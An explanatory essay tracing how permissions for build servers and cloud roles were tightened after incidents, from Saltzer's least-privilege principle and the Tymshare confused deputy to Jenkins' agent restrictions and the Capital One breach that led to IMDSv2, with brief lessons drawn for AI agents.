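# How permissions for earlier automation systems were tightened after incidents, and lessons for AI agents

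## Least privilege before build servers

A program that tests code, copies files to a server or publishes a software package has to read some things and change others, mostly with nobody watching, so somebody must decide beforehand what it may access. Engineers have repeatedly given such programs far more access than the work required, and have taken much of it back only after a theft, an accident or a public embarrassment. Many of the same credentials have now passed to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own actions to pursue a goal. What can people who deploy agents learn from the earlier cases, given that nobody fixes an agent's task in advance the way a programmer fixes a script's?

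Most of the later restrictions are based on least privilege, the rule that a program or user should have only the access its job needs. The rule dates from 1973, well before build servers or cloud accounts existed, and the man who wrote it down already had a fair idea why programmers would break it.

### The working vocabulary

Each time a programmer sends a code change to a shared repository, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests the software. Each CI job runs on a machine called a runner.

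Suppose the tests pass and the job then uploads the new version to a rented cloud server. The cloud provider accepts uploads only from authorized users, so the job presents a credential, which is any secret that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key or token. A token is a string that a system issues to a program and that lets whoever holds it perform certain actions, so a thief who copies it can perform the same actions. Long-lived credentials work for months or until someone revokes them, while short-lived ones expire within minutes or hours.

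On the provider's side, identity and access management (IAM) controls what each account may do. The upload job probably runs under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Its token or role has a scope, the list of actions and resources it covers. The scope might allow writing to one storage folder, or doing anything in the company's cloud. The upload succeeds either way, so watching the job run normally doesn't reveal which scope it has. The broader scope has a larger blast radius, which is everything that misuse of one credential or program could damage.

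The default setting also matters because a busy team may never choose another, which in effect leaves the choice to the vendor.

### A principle and an early diagnosis

Least privilege came out of Multics, a time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed with protection in mind from the start. On 14 February 1973 Jerome Saltzer, one of its designers, circulated a short working note among his colleagues titled *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973). He wrote that every program should get "the least privilege necessary to get its job done", and credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency, who had earlier worked on the same MIT project.

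Saltzer's immediate concern was auditing. He wanted a version of Multics that someone could certify as secure by reading its code. His worst example was ring zero, the innermost and most trusted part of the system, where a program that used pointer variables (variables that hold a memory address) could reach any data in the ring. To vouch for just the traffic controller, an auditor had to inspect every ring-zero program with a pointer in it and check that none could alter the controller's table of active processes. The auditor could skip the command processor, which ran outside ring zero because it didn't need supervisor privileges. Saltzer wanted to remove both the connections that programs didn't need and the potential for such connections. That requirement rules out the common excuse that a program has broad access but never uses it.

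Saltzer reported that he had so far found no case in which least privilege seriously conflicted with the system's purpose or with another design principle. Most violations seemed to occur "in the name of short-term programming convenience" or where no other goal guided the designer.

This is one designer's impression of one system, in an informal note, and Saltzer expected further auditing to turn up more. It also rests on the unstated assumption that every Multics program had a job its author could write down, which is less true of an AI agent. Still, the diagnosis is specific enough to test against later cases. If Saltzer was right, engineers who remove a permission after an incident should usually find that the program works about as well without it.

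A month later Saltzer was circulating a longer draft, *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1973). It listed nine design principles, with least privilege sixth, and gave another reason for least privilege, which was that it reduces the effect of accidents. Saltzer also wrote that users of earlier systems had ignored or bypassed protection mechanisms because they found them inconvenient. Where a single administrator had to set every permission, he became a bottleneck, and users developed habits of working around him.

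The same draft shows how useful a default could be on a real system. Multics kept an access control list for each stored object, which named who could use it and how. Hardly anyone wants to write such a list for every new file, so each directory had an initial list that Multics copied onto whatever a user created there. Users had to act only if they wanted something different. Saltzer also described a private compartment that would give a program less access than the person running it. It was meant for people who had borrowed a program without inspecting it and wanted to keep it away from some of their own files. In the spring of 1973 MIT had not finished this feature, and most of it existed only as a design.

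### Four principles from 1975

Two years later Saltzer and a colleague, Michael Schroeder, turned this material into *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial that security courses still cite. It gives eight principles, four of which bear directly on automation.

Least privilege now covered every program and every user. It limited the damage from an accident or error and reduced the interactions among privileged programs, so someone investigating a misuse had fewer programs to examine. A user responsible for valuable data might also want a second identity, without access to that data, to prevent accidents during unrelated work. Service accounts extend this idea of separate identities to programs.

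"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" traces the principle of fail-safe defaults to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and identify the conditions under which access is allowed. The paper argues that this makes mistakes easier to detect. An error in a mechanism that grants access will probably cause a refusal, which somebody reports and the designer fixes within days. An error in a mechanism that blocks access tends to let in someone who should have stayed out, and in normal use nobody notices. Scopes follow the same pattern. A CI job with too little access fails on its first run, while one with too much can run for years without anybody having cause to check.

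Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They also saw that revoking access to a file while someone is using it is awkward, since letting that person finish may be unacceptable and cutting them off may ruin their work. A long-lived token is a remembered result of an earlier check. Unless the system checks at each use whether the holder should still have access, the token keeps working after the reason for granting it has gone.

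They used "psychological acceptability" to mean that controls should be easy enough for people to routinely apply correctly. A user who has to translate a simple protection goal into a very different specification language will make mistakes.

Saltzer and Schroeder said the principles worked best as warnings rather than as absolute rules. They treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

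The four principles have not been equally successful. Smith (2012), a textbook author who revisited the list after 37 years, looked at a dozen information security textbooks and found least privilege in almost all of them, usually under its own name. Fail-safe defaults also appeared, often as "deny by default". Complete mediation had fared worse because modern networks divide the decision among firewalls, mail filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to decide alone. People praised psychological acceptability as a goal but seldom achieved it. Smith's example was graphical tools for file permissions, where users needed expert knowledge of the existing permissions to predict the effect of a change. By 2012, students were widely taught least privilege, but the controls for applying it were still hard to use, which made the shortcuts Saltzer had complained about likely.

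Saltzer (1975) also wrote up real failures for his students in *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, disguising some of the settings. In one case, a programmer received temporary permission to modify the core of a time-sharing system because this was the quickest way to solve a user's problem. He solved it, but he also added a hidden feature that reset an account's recorded usage to zero, which gave him and his friends free computer time for months.

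Two other incidents came from CTSS, MIT's earlier time-sharing system, and involved tools that worked with an administrator's access. In the first, the administrator's automated job updated the accounting and password files every midnight. CTSS did not clear memory before assigning it to another program, so a user wrote a program that started shortly before midnight, requested more memory every few seconds, and searched it for his own password. Next to his password he found part of the file that matched names to passwords. In the second, the administrator was editing the master user list while an operator at another terminal edited the "message of the day", which everyone saw at login. The editing program kept its working copy in the current directory under a name set by the program, and both sessions used the same name. The list, including passwords, ended up at the bottom of the message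 of the day. Neither man had done anything improper, and the editing program exposed the passwords using access that both of them legitimately had.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The best-known failure of this sort happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy, who was there, told the story in 1988 and said it was nearly true, with inessential details changed. It centres on a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into something a machine can run.

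In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy writes that the compiler was stored in a system directory named SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file in SYSX. Ordinary customers could not write to that directory. To let the compiler write there, the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed any program that had it to write files in its own home directory.

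The company's billing file was also in SYSX. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed this because of the compiler's licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy considers three checks the compiler could make and finds problems with each. It could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write into SYSX, but the programmers had written the output code before the name SYSX existed, and some people had legitimate access to that directory and might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler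 each time a new one was added.

An odder problem underlies all three attempts. The output code was correct when it was written, but it became wrong without anyone editing it when the staff added the licence, because a permission granted for one function is available to every other function in the same program. To foresee this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy says that even after finding those situations it was not clear what to do about them.

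Least privilege would have reduced the damage without stopping the misuse. The compiler needed to write only one file, but its licence covered a whole directory. If Tymshare's staff had been able to narrow the licence to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived. Even then, a customer could have destroyed the statistics file by naming it as the output, and Hardy reminds anyone attempting a different solution that this file needs protection too.

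Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence. It should have used the licence to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which one applied to a given request. He called it a confused deputy, meaning a program that one party leads into misusing authority that another party gave it. The compiler was a build tool that did on request what CI servers would later do on every change.

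Tymshare's first repair was a new system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file. If it selected the customer's, a request to open the billing file would correctly fail. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Programs also held authority over things other than files, and the call did not extend to those in any obvious way. The changes spread through the system. The general rules for opening a file also kept growing. New allowances opened holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke programs that had been working. The last time Hardy wrote the rules out, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

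### Naming and permission as one act

Before the accident, Hardy had known about a different approach, capabilities, an idea that goes back to Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. He had thought them neat but unnecessary, and the accident changed his mind. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises whoever holds it to use that resource.

In a capability system, the staff give the compiler a capability for the statistics file when they install it. A customer who wants debugging output opens a file he is allowed to write and passes the compiler a capability for that file. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. Because the customer passes a capability instead of a file name, the compiler doesn't need to check whether he may write to the file. A customer without access to the billing file or the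 statistics file has no capability for either, so he can't make the compiler write his debugging output there.

Saltzer and Schroeder had already distinguished two kinds of guard. One holds a list of people who may enter, like a shop clerk with a list of credit customers, and the other accepts a ticket, the way a lock accepts a key. Access control lists work the first way and capabilities the second. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explained why the two are not interchangeable, although they look so in a static picture of who can reach what, and many people had concluded that they were. An access control list sits with the resource and names its users, so a program must refer to the resource separately, normally by a text name that anybody can type. The name carries no permission, and a program can pass it along without having any right to the resource. A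 capability system can rule that out, a property they labelled "No Designation Without Authority".

Miller and colleagues found a second difference between access lists and capability systems that matters for automation. Access lists are only manageable to keep up to date if the names on them change slowly. In practice the names therefore stand for user accounts, and they knew of no list-based system that treated each running program as a separate party. Everything that runs under an account gets the account's full access. A capability system can give each running instance its own set of permissions, which is much closer to least privilege.

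The 1975 paper lists the well-known drawbacks of capabilities. Once Doe has given Smith a capability, Doe cannot disable a copy that Smith has stored. Smith can also copy it for others without Doe finding out. To find out who can currently reach his file, Doe has to search the whole system for copies. Miller and colleagues addressed the first drawback with a go-between. To lend Bob access to a resource, Alice gives him a capability for a small forwarding program and keeps the ability to turn the forwarding off. When she turns it off, Bob still has his capability, but neither it nor any copy he has passed on reaches the resource. Saltzer and Schroeder had already observed that revocation requires this kind of indirection. Alice still cannot use the go-between to see who holds copies, so the last drawback largely remains.

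Hardy's enthusiasm for capabilities also calls for slight caution, since he was a senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used them throughout. He reported that his capability systems were usually smaller than comparable list-based ones and had excellent performance, but the paper gives no measurements. It is easier to believe his warning that systems that added capabilities on top of the traditional mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

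In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list exchange from July 2026, Karp and Miller (2026) discussed whether a capability system makes it possible to build a deputy that nobody can confuse. In Miller's loose version of the argument, a deputy is safe if it refers to things only by capabilities. A program that also accepts a name in text and looks it up with its own authority can be confused as the compiler was. Language models take in nearly everything as text, which is one reason the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes systems that use them as "inherently confusable".

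Most of the industry stayed with lists and accounts. The confused deputy did not become common knowledge even among specialists. In *Relevant to the recent thread* (Karp and Kemp, 2025), Alan Karp, who had been raising it at an identity-management workshop for over 15 years, guessed that about a quarter of the people he asked knew anything about it. This is one campaigner's anecdote, but the workshop's attendees design login and permission systems for a living.

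The tokens these systems issue work for whoever holds them, as a ticket does, so they are worth stealing and hard to trace once copied. Unlike Hardy's capability, a token usually covers many resources, and the program still picks one by name. Suppose a CI job has a token that can write to forty repositories, and the job reads the name of the repository to update from a file that outsiders can edit. Anyone who edits that file can make the job write to any of the forty, just as the Tymshare customer made the compiler overwrite the billing records.

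## Jenkins: build machines that could command the server

Jenkins is an open-source CI program that companies usually run on their own hardware. A central server stores the job definitions, build records and credentials, and decides when each job starts. It sends jobs to build machines, which fetch the code, compile it and run the tests. In Jenkins terminology, the server is the "controller" (formerly "master") and a build machine is an "agent" (formerly "slave"). A build machine runs whatever code developers have just submitted, so an attacker can often take it over more easily than the server, which holds most of the valuable data.

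For years Jenkins barely separated its server from its build machines. The October 2014 Jenkins security advisory described them as having behaved as if they formed "a single distributed process". A build machine could command the server to do almost anything the server's operating system allowed, including opening its files and starting other jobs.

This made it easy to write plugins, which Jenkins depends on heavily. The server and the build machines send each other commands, which are small pieces of Java code that the receiver executes. The standard code for handling files also worked across the connection, so a plugin's author could open a file the same way whichever machine it was on. Saltzer had blamed this kind of programming convenience for most violations of least privilege.

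The arrangement did little harm while one person ran everything. Then larger companies began to let separate teams attach their own build machines to a shared server, and anyone who owned one of these machines could run any code they chose on the server. The developers admitted that they had not explained the "single process" assumption well to users.

### The wall of 2014

Jenkins released the fix, tracked as SECURITY-144, in version 1.587 and in long-term support version 1.580.1. The server stopped loading code that build machines supplied, so a build machine could invoke only commands already installed on the server. The developers then restricted which commands it could invoke and which files it could access.

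Most commands are meant for the server to send to a build machine. The new rules followed the principle of fail-safe defaults. A plugin's author had to mark a command explicitly before a build machine could send it to the server, and the server refused any command that nobody had classified.

Jenkins controlled file access differently, because many plugins already read and wrote files across the connection. The administrators' guide, Jenkins' *Slave To Master Access Control*, describes an ordered list of rules. Each rule allows or denies certain operations, such as reading, writing, creating or deleting, on paths that match a pattern, and the first matching rule applies. To protect the "secrets" folder while allowing access to the rest of the Jenkins directory, an administrator has to put the denial first, because the broader permission would otherwise match first and expose the secrets.

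Administrators could also add exceptions. The guide warned that exempting a command required careful analysis of its source code, and advised administrators to report the command and wait for the developers to vet it. But the settings page listed the commands that Jenkins had refused, with a checkbox beside each to allow it. Someone with a broken build and a deadline would probably tick the box. Administrators could also turn off the whole mechanism through a "kill switch" file, in which "false" meant that the protection was on. These designs fell short of the principle of "psychological acceptability" that Saltzer and Schroeder had described in 1975.

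Marking a command's direction did not make the command safe. The guide gives the example of a command that reads a file on the server and returns the contents. The command's author intends it to read one particular file, but the build machine supplies the path, so a malicious build machine can request any file. This makes the server a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The suggested fix is also similar to Hardy's. The server opens the file itself and gives the build machine only a channel to write into, so the build machine has no file name to change.

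### Broken plugins and a slow default

The developers left this access control off by default "for compatibility reasons". Plugins had to be adapted to it, and an old plugin could fail in the middle of a legitimate build. One of the guide's sample error messages shows the server refusing the Git plugin's request for private keys. The guide conceded that a blocked file access might be an active attack or an outdated plugin working normally, so the block itself was little help in deciding whether to allow the access.

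Testing had found problems in three plugins, two of which managed credentials, and the developers had fixed versions ready. Other plugins took much longer to fix. By 2021 Jenkins's built-in list of exceptions named seven commands. *JEP-235*, a later Jenkins design document, records when each plugin stopped needing its entry. Two plugins had fixes in October 2014, three between April and June 2016, and one in January 2018. The project stopped distributing the seventh.

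Debian, which packages Jenkins for its Linux system, judged the fix too intrusive to adapt for one of its releases and documented the risk instead.

No known attack prompted the 2014 change. The advisory mentions vulnerable deployments but no break-in. McAllister (2014) thanked the Jenkins project itself for reporting the flaw in Red Hat's record of it, *Bug 1147767 (CVE-2014-3665)*. The developers seem to have decided on their own that the old design no longer suited how people used Jenkins.

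A year later, the developers disclosed in an advisory, Jenkins (2015), that the new controls had never applied to build machines connecting by a method called JNLP. Jesse Glick of CloudBees, which sells a commercial version of Jenkins, found the gap. The same advisory covered a flaw reported by Akshay Dayal of Google. The server did not check the secret that JNLP machines were supposed to present, so anyone who knew a build machine's name could connect a computer in its place. The developers wrote that this allowed a takeover unless the new controls were on. But the controls did not cover JNLP machines in those versions, so administrators who had turned them on were apparently no safer from this flaw until they upgraded. Dayal's finding also undercut the idea that only companies with untrusted teams needed the controls, since an intruder could connect their own computer as a build machine.

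Jenkins 2.0 turned on the restrictions on build machines for all new installations in 2016, about a year and a half after they were introduced. This was part of a wider effort to make Jenkins secure from the start. A Jenkins planning ticket asked for a setup that an administrator would have to deliberately make insecure. Beck (2016), in *Jenkins 2.0-alpha-3 Preview Build has been released!*, told users that anyone on the same network had previously been able to reach the server while they were still setting up logins.

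Applying the new default only to new installations spared existing users a sudden failure but left many older servers exposed. The default also put pressure on plugin authors, because every new user of an outdated plugin now ran into the refusals. That pressure may explain the cluster of fixes between April and June 2016, around the time 2.0 arrived.

### Losing the off switch

The restrictions on build machines stayed optional until Daniel Beck of CloudBees examined the file rules. On 4 November 2021 the developers published an advisory, Jenkins (2021), that listed eleven ways around the rules and rated them critical as a group. The server did not check permissions for files written when an archive was unpacked, and it checked permission for a temporary file only after a build machine had created it. A build machine could also follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another location)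 out of a permitted folder, which the administrators' guide had described as a known limitation. The developers expected most of the eleven flaws to date from the original 2014 fix.

The gaps lasted seven years because the file rules worked only where a programmer had remembered to consult them, and an operation with no check succeeded. Commands were handled more safely, since the server rejected unclassified ones, but a plugin author could satisfy the requirement with an empty check. According to the Jenkins upgrade notes for November 2021, the server would now reject commands with empty checks too. Testing probably didn't help. According to JEP-235, the standard test setup for plugins left these protections off, so automated tests covered them poorly.

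Beck had found two further problems in the directories where the server keeps build records. First, one directory held copies of shared program libraries that the server trusted, so a build machine could run code on the server by replacing a library with a modified version. Administrators could not easily block this with their own rule, because the built-in rule allowing access took precedence. Second, any build machine could read and write nearly all the records of every build. The developers restricted this access to the builds running on that machine at the time. Basing the limit on the current task fits least privilege much better than using a fixed list of folders.

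After repairing the rules, the Jenkins developers removed them. In *Remove agent-to-controller kill switch, FilePath support for a2c, etc*, Beck listed this work as a follow-up to the advisory. It shipped in version 2.326 in December 2021. Administrators could no longer use the settings to turn off the barrier between build machines and the server, or add exceptions to it, and build machines could no longer use built-in features to open files on the server. The barrier became mandatory about seven years after it was introduced as an option. The long-term support line received the change in early 2022.

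JEP-235 argues that selective file access may have been a good compromise in 2014, but that it had proved error-prone and few plugins still used it. As Saltzer's diagnosis roughly predicts, most of the access had served convenience, and the software worked without it once plugin authors had adapted.

JEP-235 lists fourteen plugins or groups of plugins as incompatible with the change. Test coverage reports failed to publish, log analysis stopped, and the Maven plugin could no longer archive documentation. The Jenkins upgrade notes list updates for six of the plugins by 29 December 2021, two of them released years earlier. Others had no fix yet. Users of one plugin that read SSH keys from files on the server had to paste the keys into its settings instead. The developers had also added temporary usage reporting to find any remaining plugins that depended on the old access.

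An administrator can still allow any command and any file path by setting a Java property when starting the server. The property is obscure enough that few people will use it by accident, but it is an exception to "always enabled."

Removing the file rules did not fully protect the server either. In August 2024 the project announced another flaw in the library that connects build machines to the server, in a notice posted on Openwall (2024). A build machine could use a function for fetching program files to read any file on the server, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-43044*. Red Hat rated the flaw critical because an attacker could then run code there.

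### Builds that still run as SYSTEM

The wall limits what a build machine can request from the server, but it doesn't determine whose permissions apply when the server itself carries out a build step, such as starting a second job. By default, the server uses those of an internal user named SYSTEM, which has full permissions. According to Jenkins' current documentation, *Access Control for Builds*, a build can therefore run on any machine, create or delete jobs, and start or cancel other builds.

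Suppose a company lets a junior developer edit one test job but hides the job that releases software to customers. The developer can still start the release job by adding a step to the test job. Jenkins checks the build's permissions, not the developer's, so the release goes ahead. Jenkins's developers objected in 2014 to build machines starting other jobs, but anyone who can edit a job may still be able to start others this way.

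In April 2014, six months before the project restricted the commands build machines could send to the server, Jenkins 1.560 introduced the ability to check a build's own permissions when the build tried to start another job. According to the release notes quoted in CloudBees' *How to configure Access Control for Builds?*, "For compatibility, enforcement is skipped by default". An administrator had to install the Authorize Project plugin to give builds another identity.

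Compatibility was a harder problem here because Jenkins had no obvious identity to substitute for builds that start automatically, and CI exists largely to run such builds. The plugin could run a build with the permissions of whoever triggered it, but CloudBees notes that scheduled builds, and those that Jenkins starts after checking a repository for changes, still ran as SYSTEM. Running them as an anonymous visitor would be safer, but Jenkins would then silently skip any later job that anonymous visitors could not see, and a company might not find out for some time that its releases had stopped.

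Even a partial tightening of permissions broke existing software. A Jenkins ticket describes servers where the administrator had installed the plugin but somebody had created a job without choosing an identity for it to run under. The job ran as SYSTEM, which gave it more power than a chosen identity would have. The developers changed the fallback identity on such servers to anonymous, and a Maven plugin stopped working.

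The plugin caused new problems. Users reported in Jenkins' *QueueItemAuthenticator causes Build Queue contention* that the server looked up user details so often that it periodically became unavailable. CloudBees' *Authorize Project Plugin Side Effects* describes a customer whose builds waited in the queue while machines were idle, because the builds now failed a permission check that SYSTEM had always passed.

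By 2019 the plugin's maintainer wanted to replace it. In *Replace authorize-project-plugin*, ikedam (2019) called it "fundamentally incompatible with modern Jenkins" because it did not support pipelines, the newer way of defining jobs in code. Users wanted permissions that belonged to no real person, and Jenkins had no equivalent of a cloud provider's service accounts. Glick, replying to ikedam, agreed that this was "a very longstanding need". GitHub's CI service meets this need with a separate token for each job.

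Meanwhile, Jenkins had begun warning administrators that builds ran with full permissions, and recommending this plugin. The plugin's usage rose sharply. In spring 2022, a Jenkins release removed the recommendation. The documentation now describes the plugin as "not actively maintained", and builds still run as SYSTEM by default.

The wall between build machines and the server became compulsory even though no publicized theft had prompted it. The developers could require it once plugin authors had found other ways to do the same work. Their tickets and release notes cite no attack as the reason for any of the changes to build permissions either, but builds have no comparable substitute for SYSTEM. An administrator who wants to limit builds therefore has to rely on an ageing plugin or, as CloudBees' *Restrict job triggers* recommends to its customers, on separate rules about which jobs may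 start which others.

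## Cloud accounts: the Capital One breach and broad default roles

Jenkins could not easily limit its builds because it had no ordinary identity to run them under. Cloud providers solved the identity problem early by letting customers create a separate identity for each program and choose what it may do. But many of these identities had far more access than their programs used, sometimes because a customer wrote a careless policy and sometimes because the provider assigned a powerful role automatically.

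### How a server gets its credentials

A program on a rented server may need to read files from the provider's storage. If a programmer pastes a key into the code, anyone who sees the code can copy the key. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lets the customer instead create a role, which is an identity with permissions but no password, and attach it to the server. Software on the server then gets temporary credentials for the role from the "instance metadata service", which replaces them frequently. Every server on EC2, Amazon's server-rental service, can reach this service at the same fixed internal address.

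In the original version, a program only had to send an ordinary web request to that address. The service required no password because only software running on the server could reach it. This was safe as long as that software never sent requests on behalf of an outsider.

What a thief could do with the credentials depends on the role's IAM policy. A policy statement specifies who may perform which actions on which resources, and under what conditions. When a customer attaches the policy to a role, the "who" is the role itself, so the statement leaves it out. Here is an invented policy for a server that needs to read its settings from one storage folder:

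```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

S3 is Amazon's storage service, and the asterisks mean "anything". The role can list, read, overwrite and delete everything the company stores in that account. A narrower version would be:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-settings/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0abc1234"}
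  }
}
```

The role can now only read files from the bucket (AWS's term for a folder) called "example-settings", and only when the request comes from the company's private network. AWS refuses anything that no policy statement allows, so the role can't list the names of the other buckets.

The server reads its settings equally well under either policy, and the first is much easier to write. The monitoring company Datadog suggested in its *State of AWS Security* (2022) that after one "access denied" error too many, a team may find it more convenient to loosen the policy than to work out which permission is missing. Datadog did not measure this, but its explanation for broad policies closely matches what Saltzer had written about Multics programmers.

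### What happened at Capital One

Capital One, a large US bank, kept its credit card applications in AWS storage. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied a large part of them. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes how she wrote scanners to find AWS customers with misconfigured web application firewalls. Such a firewall filters the requests that visitors send to a website. With the wrong settings, it would also let an outsider's commands reach the server behind it, and the server would carry them out.

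Capital One found the method in a file that Thompson had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The file contained three commands, which the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) describes. The first obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF usually stands for web application firewall). The second used those credentials to list the bank's more than 700 storage buckets. The third copied the contents of the buckets that the role had permission to read. The bank ran the commands and confirmed they worked.

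Thompson could not reach the metadata service from her own computer, but the firewall server could, and it made the request for her. This made the server a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The credentials were short-lived, but this offered little protection because anyone who could get one set through the firewall could go back for another. CI services later adopted short-lived credentials as a remedy after suffering thefts of their own.

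Capital One's logs recorded an attempt to reach its data on 12 March 2019. An intruder copied data on 22 and 23 March. The bank learned of this only after a stranger emailed its address for vulnerability reports on 17 July to say that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub.

Capital One says the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the records came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, and included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. The bank had encrypted or otherwise disguised some of the most sensitive fields, but Thompson still obtained about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In January 2021, while still analysing the stolen files, the bank found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were in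 them. According to the bank, the government believes it recovered the data and has no evidence that anyone used it for fraud.

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), the bank had failed to set up effective risk assessment before it began moving its systems to the cloud in about 2015. The OCC also found weak network controls, inadequate protection against data loss and poor handling of alerts, and said internal audit had missed numerous gaps. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. In its news release, the OCC (2020) said the bank had been slow to correct the problems but gave it some credit for how it had notified customers.

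The order mentions neither the breach nor the firewall's role. It is good evidence that the regulator thought the bank had managed its whole move to the cloud badly, but it doesn't show which permission was wrong. The bank also paid $190 million to settle with customers, and a judge sentenced Thompson to time served and five years' probation (Associated Press, 2022).

### Reachable credentials and a broad role

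Two separate faults made the theft possible. An outsider could obtain the role's credentials, and the role could read far more data than a firewall was likely to need.

AWS emphasised the customer's part in the breach. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes a letter of 13 August 2019 from Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief security officer. Schmidt blamed the misconfigured firewall, made worse by permissions that were "likely broader than intended". He wrote that server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider tricks a server into sending a request for them, "was not the primary factor", since an intruder who had got that far could have reached the data in other ways.

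US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren blamed the metadata service and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in October 2019 to investigate Amazon (*Wyden and Warren to FTC*, Senator Ron Wyden's office). According to their letter, Google had added mandatory protection against SSRF in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, a researcher had demonstrated the attack on AWS in 2014, and Amazon had certainly known of the weakness since mid-2018. An AWS spokesperson called the letter "baseless".

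Both sides had something to gain from their version, but both described a real fault. According to the complaint, Capital One said that the role did not list buckets in the ordinary course of business. The bank also checked one of the stolen files and found that the role had been used to open it only once between 1 January and 20 July 2019, on the day of the theft. If the role had been unable to list buckets or read card applications, the firewall would probably have worked as before and the stolen credentials would have been nearly useless.

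The other victims are evidence that the metadata service was part of the problem. Schmidt wrote that AWS knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF compromises of its customers, but the indictment alleges that Thompson took data from more than 30 organisations, including a state agency, a public university and a company that sells data protection. When that many customers fall to the same technique, it is hard to attribute everything to one bank's carelessness. AWS could have protected all of them with a single change, while each customer could only fix its own firewall and roles.

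A policy condition that accepted the role's credentials only from the bank's own network could also have helped. It would have blocked the commands Thompson sent through Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from, and through a commercial privacy service. Companies have been slow to adopt such rules, now called "data perimeters". Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 55% of the organisations it sampled used one somewhere in AWS, up from 40% in 2025. Most had attached the rules to individual storage buckets. Only 2.3% had them in the policies that cover all of an organisation's accounts, so a forgotten bucket would usually have no such protection.

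### From option to default: IMDSv2

In November 2019, four months after Capital One announced the breach, AWS released version 2 of the instance metadata service (IMDSv2). AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must first open a session by sending a PUT request, a kind of web request that normally uploads something. The service returns a secret token, which the program must include in every later request for metadata or credentials. A session lasts up to six hours, and the token works only from the server where the session began.

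Each step blocks a particular kind of relay. Websites and browsers seldom use PUT requests, and AWS found that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls would not pass them on. A reverse proxy, another type of relay, normally adds a header giving the original sender's address, so the service refuses to issue a token to any request with that header. For servers accidentally set up to route other people's traffic, AWS used a counter that every data packet carries. Each machine that forwards a packet subtracts one and discards the packet if the result is zero. The service sets the counter to one on packets containing the token, so they can't leave the server.

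Google and Microsoft had taken a simpler approach, requiring programs to add a fixed header to their requests. AWS argued that this would not stop attacks through many real SSRF flaws, because those flaws let the attacker set headers as well as the address.

These protections don't help once hostile code is running on the server, since that code can open a session like any other program. Datadog's 2026 study describes malicious software packages that collect credentials from the metadata service in this way. The role's policy then determines how much damage an attacker can do, so broad roles still had to be narrowed even after the metadata service was fixed.

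AWS left both versions on, again for compatibility, because customers had tools and scripts that relied on version 1. Customers could require version 2, but until they did, an attacker could still use version 1. AWS also told customers that version 1 was "fully secure", and repeated this four years later, which probably made switching seem less urgent.

AWS then changed the default in small steps, most of which are listed in its *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023). In February 2020, AWS began checking that new products in its marketplace worked with version 2. In October 2022, AWS (2022) let customers mark a machine image, the template from which a server starts, so that every server made from it would require version 2. Amazon's own version of Linux required version 2 from March 2023, as did servers launched through the "quick start" option in the AWS web console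 from that November. In March 2024, AWS (2024) announced an account-wide setting, which customers had to turn on separately in each region. AWS scheduled version 2 as the default for newly released types of server from mid-2024, about four and a half years after version 2 became available. Customers can still turn version 1 back on.

That last change applies only to new types of server. It doesn't affect servers already running, and customers may keep renting older types for years. AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2*, part of its security guidance, warns that servers from before mid-2024 may still accept version 1. AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* still sets out the tools and steps for customers who want their servers to accept only version 2.

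Attackers took advantage of this interval. *Old Services, New Tricks*, a May 2022 report from the security company Mandiant (Schondorfer, Zaveri and colleagues, 2022), traced one group's activity back to July 2021, when version 2 had been available for 20 months. The group broke into public web applications, took credentials from the AWS metadata service and used them to try to reach storage buckets, much as Thompson had done.

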